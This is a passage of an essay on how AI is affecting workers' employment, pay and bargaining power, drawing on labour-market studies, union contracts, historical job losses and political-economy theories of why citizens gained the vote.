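A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), finds a similar pattern in government records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed fifth of local industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Their earnings grew slightly more slowly than those of young workers elsewhere. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment.

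The paper finds that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. The timing suggests that AI was the cause, but hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around a chatbot within weeks. Employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have reduced hiring at the same time.

With fewer openings, young workers have worse alternatives to the job they hold or are offered. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has not fallen along with employment. Employers with fixed pay scales may find it easier to hire fewer beginners than to pay them less. They may also be choosing stronger candidates, who would have earned more anyway. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, so cuts to either would not show up in this data.

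### Studies that find almost nothing

The main evidence against an effect of AI comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development, customer support and teaching. The study compares chatbot users with similar workers who did not use chatbots, before and after the chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2 percent. Even workers who used chatbots daily and reported large gains in productivity earned no more than they otherwise would have.

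Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young Danes working in exposed occupations, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This seriously weakens the theory that AI has replaced beginners, because if it had, the firms using AI should be the ones that stopped hiring.

But the comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups of firms. An employer can refuse a raise or delay hiring because it expects to automate next year, and Arnoud found that earlier automation lowered pay in this way. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could reliably complete long tasks.

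The lack of raises for workers who became more productive with chatbots also has more than one possible explanation. Their employers' alternatives to keeping these workers may have improved by as much as the workers' output, or the productivity gains may have been too small to show up in pay.

In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks whether the mix of occupations is changing along with AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations at greatest risk. The Lab's October 2026 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

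That result is good evidence against mass displacement, but the test is too coarse to detect a loss confined to beginners. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in jobs for that group amounts to at most about 1 percent of all employment.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25, the group AI would be most likely to hurt. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment in this group was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

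A graduate who wanted to write software but now serves coffee counts as employed, so she would be missing from software payrolls without raising unemployment. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that the drop comes mostly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, where many would have been students. Those who stay at university for another degree don't count as unemployed either. But Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job and weren't looking for one, and still found no significant rise. A large hidden group of idle graduates is therefore unlikely, though many could be in worse jobs than they hoped for.

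One study even finds that AI has helped employment. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes research by Johnston and Makridis on local industries across the American states. Industries whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher had about 7 percent higher output and about 4 percent higher employment. The study covers total employment, so gains among experienced workers could hide losses among beginners. The figures also imply that output per worker rose by about 3 percent. If pay rose by less than that, workers could have gained jobs and still received a smaller share of what they produced.

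Most of these results are compatible. AI, or something that happened at the same time, has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, while most people who already had jobs kept them at much the same pay. The cause is still disputed. The age pattern and the link to automated tasks suggest that AI is responsible, but the Danish comparison of workplaces suggests otherwise. None of the studies can show whether slower AI development would have made a difference.

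### Fewer chances to switch

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that mass layoffs did not occur that year and that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), AI may instead be slowing hiring. In such a market, workers seldom lose their jobs but struggle to find better ones, so threatening to quit gives them less bargaining power.

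The study closest to the question of bargaining power is *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), by Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the Federal Reserve. They used a national survey that asks people whether they have changed employer since the previous month, and sorted workers by the share of their tasks that AI could speed up. In the top group, that share was at least three quarters. This group includes software developers, bookkeepers and insurance claims clerks, and makes up about 4 percent of the labour force.

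Job switching fell in every group after late 2022, and it fell most in the group most exposed to AI. It began to recover overall in the second half of 2025 but kept falling for the most exposed workers. Their unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups, mainly because unemployed people took longer to find work. Those who stayed in their jobs increasingly reported that their duties had changed.

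Ahn and Carollo also found that before language models spread, hourly pay grew about 0.79 percentage points a year faster for workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. Since then, the advantage has been about 0.37 points. Workers in industries that sought more AI skills had a larger advantage, which fell from 1.82 points to 0.25.

Exposed workers are still getting slightly larger raises than others, but their lead has shrunk. Weaker bargaining power could explain this, but so could the slump in technology hiring after the boom of 2021 and 2022. The wage estimates adjust for vacancies per job seeker in each occupation, which makes the hiring slump a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Exposed workers who changed employers still got larger raises, so an outside offer remained valuable to anyone who could get one. Hiring and job switching also picked up somewhat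 in early 2026 for the larger group of exposed workers in industries that use AI heavily, which would be unexpected if they had permanently lost bargaining power.

### What AI can do of paid work now

All of these studies describe the labour market when employers had weaker AI than they can buy today. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

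This doesn't mean that AI has replaced 41 percent of workers, or even of freelancers. The index includes only work that can be done remotely and delivered as files, which excludes the work of nurses, cooks and builders. Each project also comes with a finished brief, while much of an office job is finding out what people want, settling disputes and answering for mistakes. And a client can't know in advance which projects will succeed.

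AI's effect on a freelancer's bargaining power depends on how much it costs to check the AI's work. Suppose she charges the going rate of $600, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $100. If the AI fails, the client hires a freelancer after all. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, trying it first costs the client $695 on average, which gives the client no leverage over her. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the average falls to $462, and she has to charge less than that to be hired first. But if checking costs $250, the average at that higher success rate is $612, and she can still charge $600. The same AI can therefore weaken the position of an illustrator, whose client can see at once whether a picture is good, and barely change that of an engineer, whose work is more expensive to check.

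### What unions have won and lost

Union contracts show what terms workers could get employers to accept. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America won terms that stop American film and television studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or rights. According to the union's summary, studios also cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they are given was generated by AI. The union did not win a ban on training AI on its members' scripts and only reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal.

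The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and won a requirement that studios get performers' consent for digital replicas and pay for using them. For wholly synthetic performers, who copy no particular person, it won only notice and a chance to bargain. These contracts were an achievement, but the studios gave up little they could have used at the time. No AI could yet write a good film or act in one, so the studios still had a poor alternative to making a deal.

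Video game performers won a more unusual term in 2025, after a strike of nearly 11 months. During a strike, they can suspend their consent for companies to generate new material from their digital replicas. Without that right, a company could keep generating a striking actor's voice, so the clause limits employers' ability to continue production without the strikers.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts did even better. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, won a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and didn't settle their dispute over automation until January 2025. Their contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets ports add partly automated cranes only with job guarantees. Port automation mostly uses technology older than language models, and the dockworkers have an exceptionally strong bargaining position because about half of the country's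 seaborne trade passes through those ports.

Hotel workers in Las Vegas, who negotiated in 2023 under the threat of a strike, accepted that technology would replace some of them and bargained over compensation. A worker who loses her job to technology gets $2,000 for each year of service, or $40,000 after 20 years. That may delay her replacement, but it won't prevent it if a machine saves her employer that much every year.

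Terms like these are useful only if someone enforces them. In 2025 an arbitrator found that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing AI tools without the required notice and bargaining.

Workers can also lose their jobs to an employer's fallback that turns out not to work. In 2023 the few paid staff of the helpline at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, voted to form a union. Days after the vote became official, the charity told them it would close the helpline, and it planned to direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. It denied acting against the union and cited legal risks and growing demand. Within weeks it withdrew Tessa for giving harmful advice, but the staff did not get their jobs back.

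The unions' successes are weak evidence about workers in general, because only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. In private companies, the share is closer to one in seventeen. Most call centre workers and bookkeepers have no union contract that could include a clause about AI.

### Workers who have gained leverage

AI has increased the bargaining power of workers whose skills AI developers need. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. The employees had leverage because they had good jobs to go to and OpenAI had no fallback if nearly all of them left. Pay for such workers has risen accordingly. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about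 $250 million over four years.

A union can win workers a share of the profits from AI, as one did at SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes much of the specialised memory AI processors require. In September 2025 the company agreed with its union to distribute 10 percent of its operating profit to employees and to abolish the cap on their bonuses. American chip designers and engineers who own company shares have also gained, but many factory workers elsewhere in the supply chain have neither shares nor such an agreement.

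Electricians benefit from the race to build data centres because delays are so expensive. If a $10 billion data centre would earn 10 percent a year, each month of waiting for its wiring costs the owner more than $80 million, far more than a large raise for the electricians would. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that construction workers on data centres earned roughly a third more than those on other projects. Other builders then have to pay more to keep their staff, so some of the gain goes to people who never work on a data centre.

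These gains may not last. AI researchers are trying to automate their own work, and chip workers' bonuses will shrink if demand for AI processors falls. A finished data centre needs far fewer electricians than one under construction, so electricians' leverage depends on companies continuing to build.

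## Does the speed of the race matter to workers, or only the technology?

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and AI will eventually do the work of 300 of them. Suppose also that 3 percent of its workers retire or move to other work each year.

The occupation ends up with 700 jobs and the same software whether the change takes 15 years or three. Over 15 years, employment falls by about 2.4 percent a year. More workers than that leave on their own, so employers need no layoffs and can still hire about 80 newcomers. Over three years, employment falls by about 11 percent a year. Only about 80 people leave on their own in that time, so employers lay off another 220.

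The slow path has losers too. An occupation that stayed at 1,000 people would have hired 450 newcomers in those 15 years, so about 370 people have to start in another occupation. But missing an opening usually does less harm than losing a job that someone has built skills for and relies on to pay a mortgage.

Perhaps 3 percent is too low. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that natural turnover can reduce staff as much as layoffs would "in a few years". That is plausible for one firm. If 10 percent of its staff leave every year, it can shrink by 30 percent in under three and a half years just by not replacing them. But many of those people leave for the same job at another firm, and if every firm is shrinking, they can't find one and don't leave. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find in *Economic Scenarios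 for Transformative AI* that when American job seekers' chance of finding work fell by 10 percent, quits fell by about 5 percent.

Extra years also give people time to retrain and the economy time to produce new kinds of work. A union with a six-year contract, like the American dockworkers', would renegotiate at least twice in 15 years and perhaps not at all in three. Legislatures are also slow, and Amodei lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, although his main argument for it is safety. More time doesn't guarantee any of this. Federal Reserve governor Barr warns in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that fast adoption leaves less time to adapt, but he also calls the record of helping workers through such changes "not encouraging".

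### What happened when jobs disappeared before

Germany's plan to close its lignite mines closely matches the example, because the closure is settled and only the date is in dispute. *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2021) uses German coal workers' employment records to estimate how much lifetime income they would lose under different closing dates if they received no compensation.

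| Closing date | Cost to workers |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | €4.15 billion |
| 2030 | €2.19 billion |
| 2038 | €1.45 billion |

The cost falls mainly because miners retire. Haywood and colleagues project that the workforce would shrink from 10,829 in 2017 to 4,941 by 2030 if the mines hired nobody. Workers in an occupation full of 30-year-olds would gain much less from the same delay.

Losing a job costs each miner about €155,000, or 5.8 years' pay. Less than 3 percent of that comes from time spent unemployed. Nearly all of it comes from the next job, which pays less and is less secure. Retraining that gets people back to work quickly would therefore not prevent most of the loss.

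Haywood and colleagues estimate that the cost of a 2030 closure would fall by over 90 percent if the government topped up the pay of miners who took worse-paid jobs, for five years each. Waiting until 2038 would reduce the cost by only a third. The top-ups would require about €615 million. The 90 percent estimate is optimistic because it assumes that miners who move to other jobs lose nothing, even after the top-ups end.

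A schedule doesn't prevent all the harm either. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) finds that Germany's phase-out law reduced affected workers' annual earnings by 8.6 percent. Almost all of the loss was among workers in power generation, whom the mining study left out.

Britain closed its mines much faster, and the industry lost more than 200,000 jobs, about 90 percent of the total, between 1980 and 1994. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 2,000 displaced miners with similar factory workers. The miners earned 80 to 90 percent less in the first year and still earned 20 to 30 percent less after 15 years. In total they lost between four and six years' pay, compared with about 1.7 years' pay in a well-known study of mass layoffs.

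Miners had specialised skills and lived where there was little other work, which may explain their losses better than the speed of the closures does. The loss per displaced miner is also about the same in the German estimates as in the British ones, although the methods differ. A slower closure mostly changes how many people lose their jobs.

Competition from Chinese imports shows how long labour markets can take to adjust. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks American workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the places hit by imports more than replaced the manufacturing jobs they had lost, but the new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job. Few former factory workers moved into them, and the workers who were in these places when the shock came never fully recovered their earnings. If labour markets adjust mainly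 as one generation replaces another, a change spread over 30 years can do workers little harm, but the same change over five years will affect most of them in mid-career.

### A queue for retraining

None of these cases isolates the effect of speed. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) does so in a model where AI always takes over 35 percent of work and only the time it takes varies. AI goes from 10 to 90 percent of its final use in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path.

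Displaced workers need retraining, and in the main case the retraining system can return at most 2.6 percent of the workforce to jobs each year. That equals the peak number displaced on the slow path. On the fast path the peak is nearly 9 percent, so a queue builds up. People wait longer, and those who finish retraining enter the same occupations at once and push down pay there. As a result, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent on the slow path to 26 percent on the fast path, or from about 2.5 to 8 percent of the whole workforce.

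The 8 percent comes from American survey data, but the result depends heavily on how many people a country could retrain in a year, which nobody has measured. Still, in the model, the technology is not all that matters. The same machines end up doing the same work, but three times as many people drop out along the way when the transition is faster.

### From the developers to the employers

Competition among developers affects workers partly through the price of AI. In the wage formula used earlier, a worker who produces 100 and could earn 50 elsewhere gets 60 if AI could do her work at a cost of 70. If a price war cuts that cost to 60, her employer's fallback improves by 10 and her wage drops to 55, even though the AI is no more capable.

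Earlier release brings that day forward. One company's restraint does little to postpone it, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's 14-day wait suggests.

Developers also compete for business customers, which gives them a reason to promise a lot. Employers may act on these promises before the product works. In a Harvard Business Review survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent of executives had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. Nobody knows how much of this anticipation comes from marketing. AI may also be an excuse for some of the cuts, since 59 percent of American hiring managers in another survey said they emphasise AI when explaining cuts because it sounds better than financial trouble.

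### The race among employers

Employers also race one another to automate, whoever sells them the AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* calculates how far this takes them beyond what they themselves would like. Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one job, and ℓ the spending that firms lose because the displaced worker is poorer. *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how quickly further jobs become harder to automate. Each firm bears only its own share of the lost spending, so it automates this fraction of its jobs:

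(s − ℓ/N) / k

The firms' joint profits would be highest at a lower fraction:

(s − ℓ) / k

Take a worker paid 100 whose job AI can do for 30, so that the firm saves 70. She would have spent half her income on these firms' products, and after losing her job she recovers only 30 percent of her pay, so the firms lose 35 in sales. With *k* at 100:

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Profit gained per original job |
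| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 35% | 6.1 |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| Seven | 65% | 1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

When there are very many firms, owners gain nothing from automating 70 percent of the jobs, and workers lose about half their income. A firm that held back alone would still be worse off, because it would lose the savings and suffer nearly all of the same fall in sales. AI that raises output as well as cutting costs widens the gap, since each firm hopes to take customers from the others and the gains they hope for cancel out.

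A basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change these choices, because neither alters what a firm gains by automating one more job. A tax on automation would change them, and with seven firms it would have to be 30 per job.

The model does not include time, but speed can affect its results by changing how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If a slower pace let them recover 70 percent instead of 30, the gap between how much seven firms automate and how much they would jointly prefer to automate would shrink from 30 percentage points to 13. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs than before, the firms would automate too little.

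I doubt that the trap is as hard to escape as the table suggests. Owners spend some of their profits too, and a central bank can make up for weak demand by cutting interest rates. But Levy Yeyati finds another cost that employers ignore. At the peak of the slow path, each additional displaced worker lengthens the queue enough to cost the others in it a combined 1.3 years of average earnings. Lower interest rates don't address this cost because they don't train workers.

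### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, work out how three paths for AI would affect the American economy. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up about 62 percent of employment, and all others.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
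| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital get the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues explain that investors can eventually build enough machines to bring the return on capital back to normal and pass the gains on to wages, but they can't do so by 2030. The average wage in the extreme scenario is 9 percent lower than without AI if capital responds very slowly, and 30 percent higher if it responds at once. The long-run gain for workers depends on people remaining necessary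 for much of the work, and the model assumes that AI does no physical jobs.

The scenarios don't isolate the effect of speed, because AI is also more disruptive in the faster ones. It replaces people in half of its uses in the modest scenario and in 90 percent in the extreme one, where it also creates no new tasks for people. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and it leaves out government responses and the fall in spending that drives the layoff trap. Peter McCrory, a co-author, says that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize", according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). He may be right, but the model doesn't include that choice.

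The table also shows that not all workers would benefit from delay. An accountant would gain from a slower path, but an electrician, whose pay is a third higher in the extreme scenario, would lose.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the race between AI developers matters much less to workers than this implies. In their original essay, they expected transformative effects only "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Their 2026 article looks at software engineering, where adoption has been fastest. AI agents led programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub to write eight times as many lines of code but publish only 30 percent more releases. Someone still had to decide what to build, check it and answer for it. They think better models won't remove those tasks, because people want someone to be accountable. They would rather control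 how organisations use AI, through liability and the rules of each industry, than slow its development.

There is good evidence that AI has not caused mass layoffs. New York asks companies whether AI contributed to a large layoff, and by late May 2026 only one had said it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

But they also report research by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After five years, that would leave about 14 percent fewer jobs than otherwise, a slightly faster change than the 15-year decline in the opening example. The finding fits their view that AI affects employment through hiring rather than layoffs, and it suggests that organisations slow the change without stopping it.

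If they are right, slowing frontier AI development would do little for workers in the next few years, since employers still have plenty of existing AI to adopt. It would matter more once employers had caught up or AI companies began to compete with them directly. The effect on workers could be sudden even if AI improves smoothly. *Organizing Intelligence* describes how people could lose jobs gradually at first, and then the firms that employ only people could disappear all at once. Slower progress would delay their disappearance but not make it more gradual.

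Some evidence suggests that workers would at least get a warning. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) finds that AI has been improving across many text-based tasks at once, and is unlikely to go from worse than people to better than them at a narrow set of tasks within a year. But AI is also improving at the jobs a worker could most obviously switch to, so someone who leaves bookkeeping for payroll may have to move again.

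### What delay would cost

Competition among developers also helps some workers. Cheap AI lets a bookkeeper handle more clients on her own, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to evidence that AI makes it easier to start a business. Suppose the price war that raised her employer's fallback from 30 to 40 also raised what she could earn on her own from 50 to 60. Her pay would stay at 60, but her employer would now lose nothing if she left. If thousands of other bookkeepers also set up on their own, the fees they could charge would fall.

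Delay postpones the benefits of AI for everyone, including the sick. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Levy Yeyati calculates that, for output and jobs, the fast path is worth its cost if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent. Estimates based on OECD research range from about 4 to 9 percent, so the gain may or may not reach that threshold. The calculation gives a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same weight as a dollar gained by a shareholder, and it values time out of work at 58 percent of a wage. If only output counts, the threshold rises to 12 percent, above even the high estimate.

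Doubling the capacity to retrain people would lower the 7.2 percent to 3.4 percent, and then even the low estimate would be enough to justify the fast path. The faster a government adds training places, the less it needs to slow AI down.

Slower AI development may only delay workers' loss of bargaining power. If AI can eventually do a claims handler's job for a fifth of her pay, her employer will have just as good an alternative to employing her whether that takes three years or 15. If it takes 15, more of her colleagues will have retired and fewer young people will have trained for the work. Those who remain will be better off only if workers have won contracts and laws that protect them while employers still needed them.

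## Why might citizens' political power depend on their labour?

A claims handler whose employer no longer needs her can still vote for a government that taxes the employer and gives her some of the money. Step 3 of the argument holds only if her vote also counts for less once the economy can do without her work. Writers who expect this rely on theories of why rulers first shared power with ordinary people.

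### Why rulers extended the vote

A small, rich minority governed Britain at the start of the nineteenth century. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, by which time most men had it. This is puzzling, because the rich could foresee that poor voters would tax them. Taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite gave way because it feared revolution. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, reduces the condition under which the poor gain by revolting to one line:

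θ > μ

Here θ is the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ is the share of output that a revolt would destroy. Suppose output is 100, the rich receive 60, and a revolt would destroy 40. The poor have 40 now and would share the remaining 60 after a revolt, so they would gain by revolting.

The elite could offer the poor money instead of the vote. But protest movements break up, and the elite then has no reason to keep paying. In its explanation of the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared in 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) notes that such promises are often not credible for this reason. The vote solves the problem because poor voters can then set the tax themselves every year.

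Suppose the elite can transfer at most 25 a year to the poor, because higher taxes would drive business out of the taxed economy.

| | What the poor get in an average year |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 40 |
| They revolt | 60 |
| The elite pays when threatened, one year in five | 45 |
| The elite pays when threatened, nine years in ten | 62.5 |
| They get the vote | 65 |

If the threat appears one year in five, the poor do better by revolting than by trusting the elite. The elite therefore extends the vote and keeps 35 instead of losing everything. If the threat appears nine years in ten, the payments come often enough to prevent a revolt, and the elite stays in power.

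A labour movement that is always dangerous may therefore win money rather than the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper, and in his lectures Acemoglu distinguishes the two outcomes less sharply. Under some intermediate conditions, the elite extends the vote only some of the time, and revolutions sometimes happen.

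The theory fits British history fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had broken out repeatedly over the previous 20 years. The 1867 reform, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that other European countries also extended voting rights further when revolution threatened. However, part of their evidence comes from upheaval in neighbouring countries, which can spread democratic ideas as well as fear of revolution.

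Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed to the extension of the vote, especially to women. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* objects that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. If so, the elite could not have paid the poor through taxes, as it can in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But an elite without the means to pay would have found it even harder to make a believable promise to redistribute.

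The evidence is weaker on what voters do with their power. Income inequality in England and Wales fell by nearly a third between 1871 and 1901, as the theory predicts. However, Acemoglu reports in his lectures that, across many countries, democracies collect more tax but have little or no effect on inequality. A country could therefore keep holding elections without sharing the gains from AI.

The theory also gives labour almost no role, which leaves a gap in the argument about AI. In the theory, the poor are dangerous because there are many of them and they can organise, and they would be just as dangerous if none of them had jobs. Linking automation to democracy therefore requires a further explanation of how work gives people political power.

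### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

Strikes are the most direct link between citizens' labour and their political power. Suppose a general strike would stop 60 percent of a country's output, while giving the strikers the vote would cost its rulers 20 percent through the taxes new voters would impose. The rulers would concede, because they would lose less that way. But if automation kept most production going, so that the same strike stopped only 10 percent of output, they would refuse, because the strike would now cost them less than the concession.

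The strikers can still win any concession that would cost rulers less than 10 percent, such as a modest rise in pensions, but they can no longer force a large one, such as the vote.

The example assumes that the strike lasts until somebody gives in. If the rulers expect it to collapse after a month, they expect even a 60 percent stoppage to lose them only 5 percent of a year's output, while the concession would burden them every year. Two Belgian strikes show how much endurance matters. In 1893 a general strike won every adult man a vote within a week, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. In 1902 a larger strike for equal votes failed because the government held out, not because machines could replace the strikers.

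Workers at a bottleneck could still stop 60 percent of output, but they might accept a large raise instead of using that power on everyone's behalf.

Taxes also link citizens' political power to their labour. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to pay. Drago and Laine note that taxes on companies provided only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Most of the rest comes from people's pay and spending. If taxes on AI profits replaced that money, a government would lose much less when its citizens were poor or uncooperative, and would depend instead on whoever earned the profits.

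Rulers' need for soldiers can also give citizens power. In an ancient example from Drago and Laine, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, which concentrated power in that elite's hands. Once smiths learned to work iron, which was plentiful, rulers could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more widely. More recently, Britain gave all adult men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions, many of whom had been unable to vote. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again by letting a few people field an army.

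Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* combines these accounts, describing elites who grudgingly accepted a wider vote for the sake of growth, military strength and social peace. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav put more weight on schooling. In their theory, summarised in Acemoglu's lectures, factory owners gained from a wider vote because it led to the educated workforce they needed. The Princeton political scientist Carles Boix traces democracy partly to how industrialisation changed employment and partly to the higher living standards it brought.

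These explanations have very different implications for AI.

| Why rulers shared power | What AI could change |
| --- | --- |
| They feared revolt | AI could help them prevent or defeat one |
| They feared strikes | Machines could keep production going |
| They needed taxes | AI profits could replace taxes on pay and spending |
| They needed soldiers | Machines could fight and police |
| They needed educated workers | AI could do the educated work |
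| Rivals within the elite wanted popular support | Little, as long as elections decide who governs |
| Living standards rose | AI could raise them further |

Historians cannot say how much each factor contributed to citizens' political power, because the factors mostly appeared together. Britain industrialised, taxed more people, raised larger armies and saw more strikes over the same hundred years. Someone who thinks citizens gained power mainly because of the need for workers and soldiers has much more reason to worry about AI than someone who credits living standards or rivalry within the elite.

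### How AI would weaken citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case that AI would undo citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to run. A tax office needs most people to pay without resisting, and a police force needs officers, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

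Kulveit and colleagues' crucial premise is that people lose influence through both strikes and votes as institutions come to need them less. This is easy to see for strikes but less obvious for votes, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. They answer that elections might continue but matter less. Politicians could increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law means, until citizens could no longer follow or criticise what their government did.

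Countries might hand their lawmaking to AI, but job losses would not be the cause. A country could keep human lawmakers or replace them with AI whether everyone worked or nobody did.

The other premises explain why the problem would spread instead of correcting itself. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend the money on influencing law and public opinion. Even a sensible remedy, such as the government paying everyone an income to make up for lost wages, could backfire, because people would depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose any real ability to command resources or influence events.

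They support these links with examples rather than measurements, such as the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Yet many governments went on to tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors, so a rich industry can still lose to the public in the end. The example cannot show whether the public would have won if the companies had also supplied most of the government's revenue.

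AI might make revolt, the danger at the centre of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, more attractive. Suppose AI raised the share of income going to the rich from 60 to 80 percent, and a revolt would still destroy 40 percent of output. The poor would have 20 percent, and by revolting they could take the remaining 60 percent, three times as much. Displaced workers would also have less to lose. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) describe the threat of revolt as strongest when people lose little through unrest, for instance in a recession. Taken literally, the theory implies that mass unemployment would make rulers more willing to share power.

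The basic model assumes that revolts succeed, and AI reverses this result only if it also makes them fail. Acemoglu's lectures add the option of repression, which rulers choose when its cost is low enough. Greater inequality makes them willing to accept a higher cost, because they would then lose more under democracy. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest and that it helped them suppress further unrest. Machines that work as designed would also fire on a crowd when police officers or soldiers might refuse.

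Step 3 therefore depends at least as much on AI in policing and war as on AI in offices. If AI took most jobs but governments still relied on human soldiers and police, unemployed citizens would be poor, numerous and hard to ignore. If AI replaced the soldiers and police first, citizens could lose their last resort while most of them still had jobs.

### AI systems, owners or the state?

Writers who expect citizens to lose influence disagree about who would gain it.

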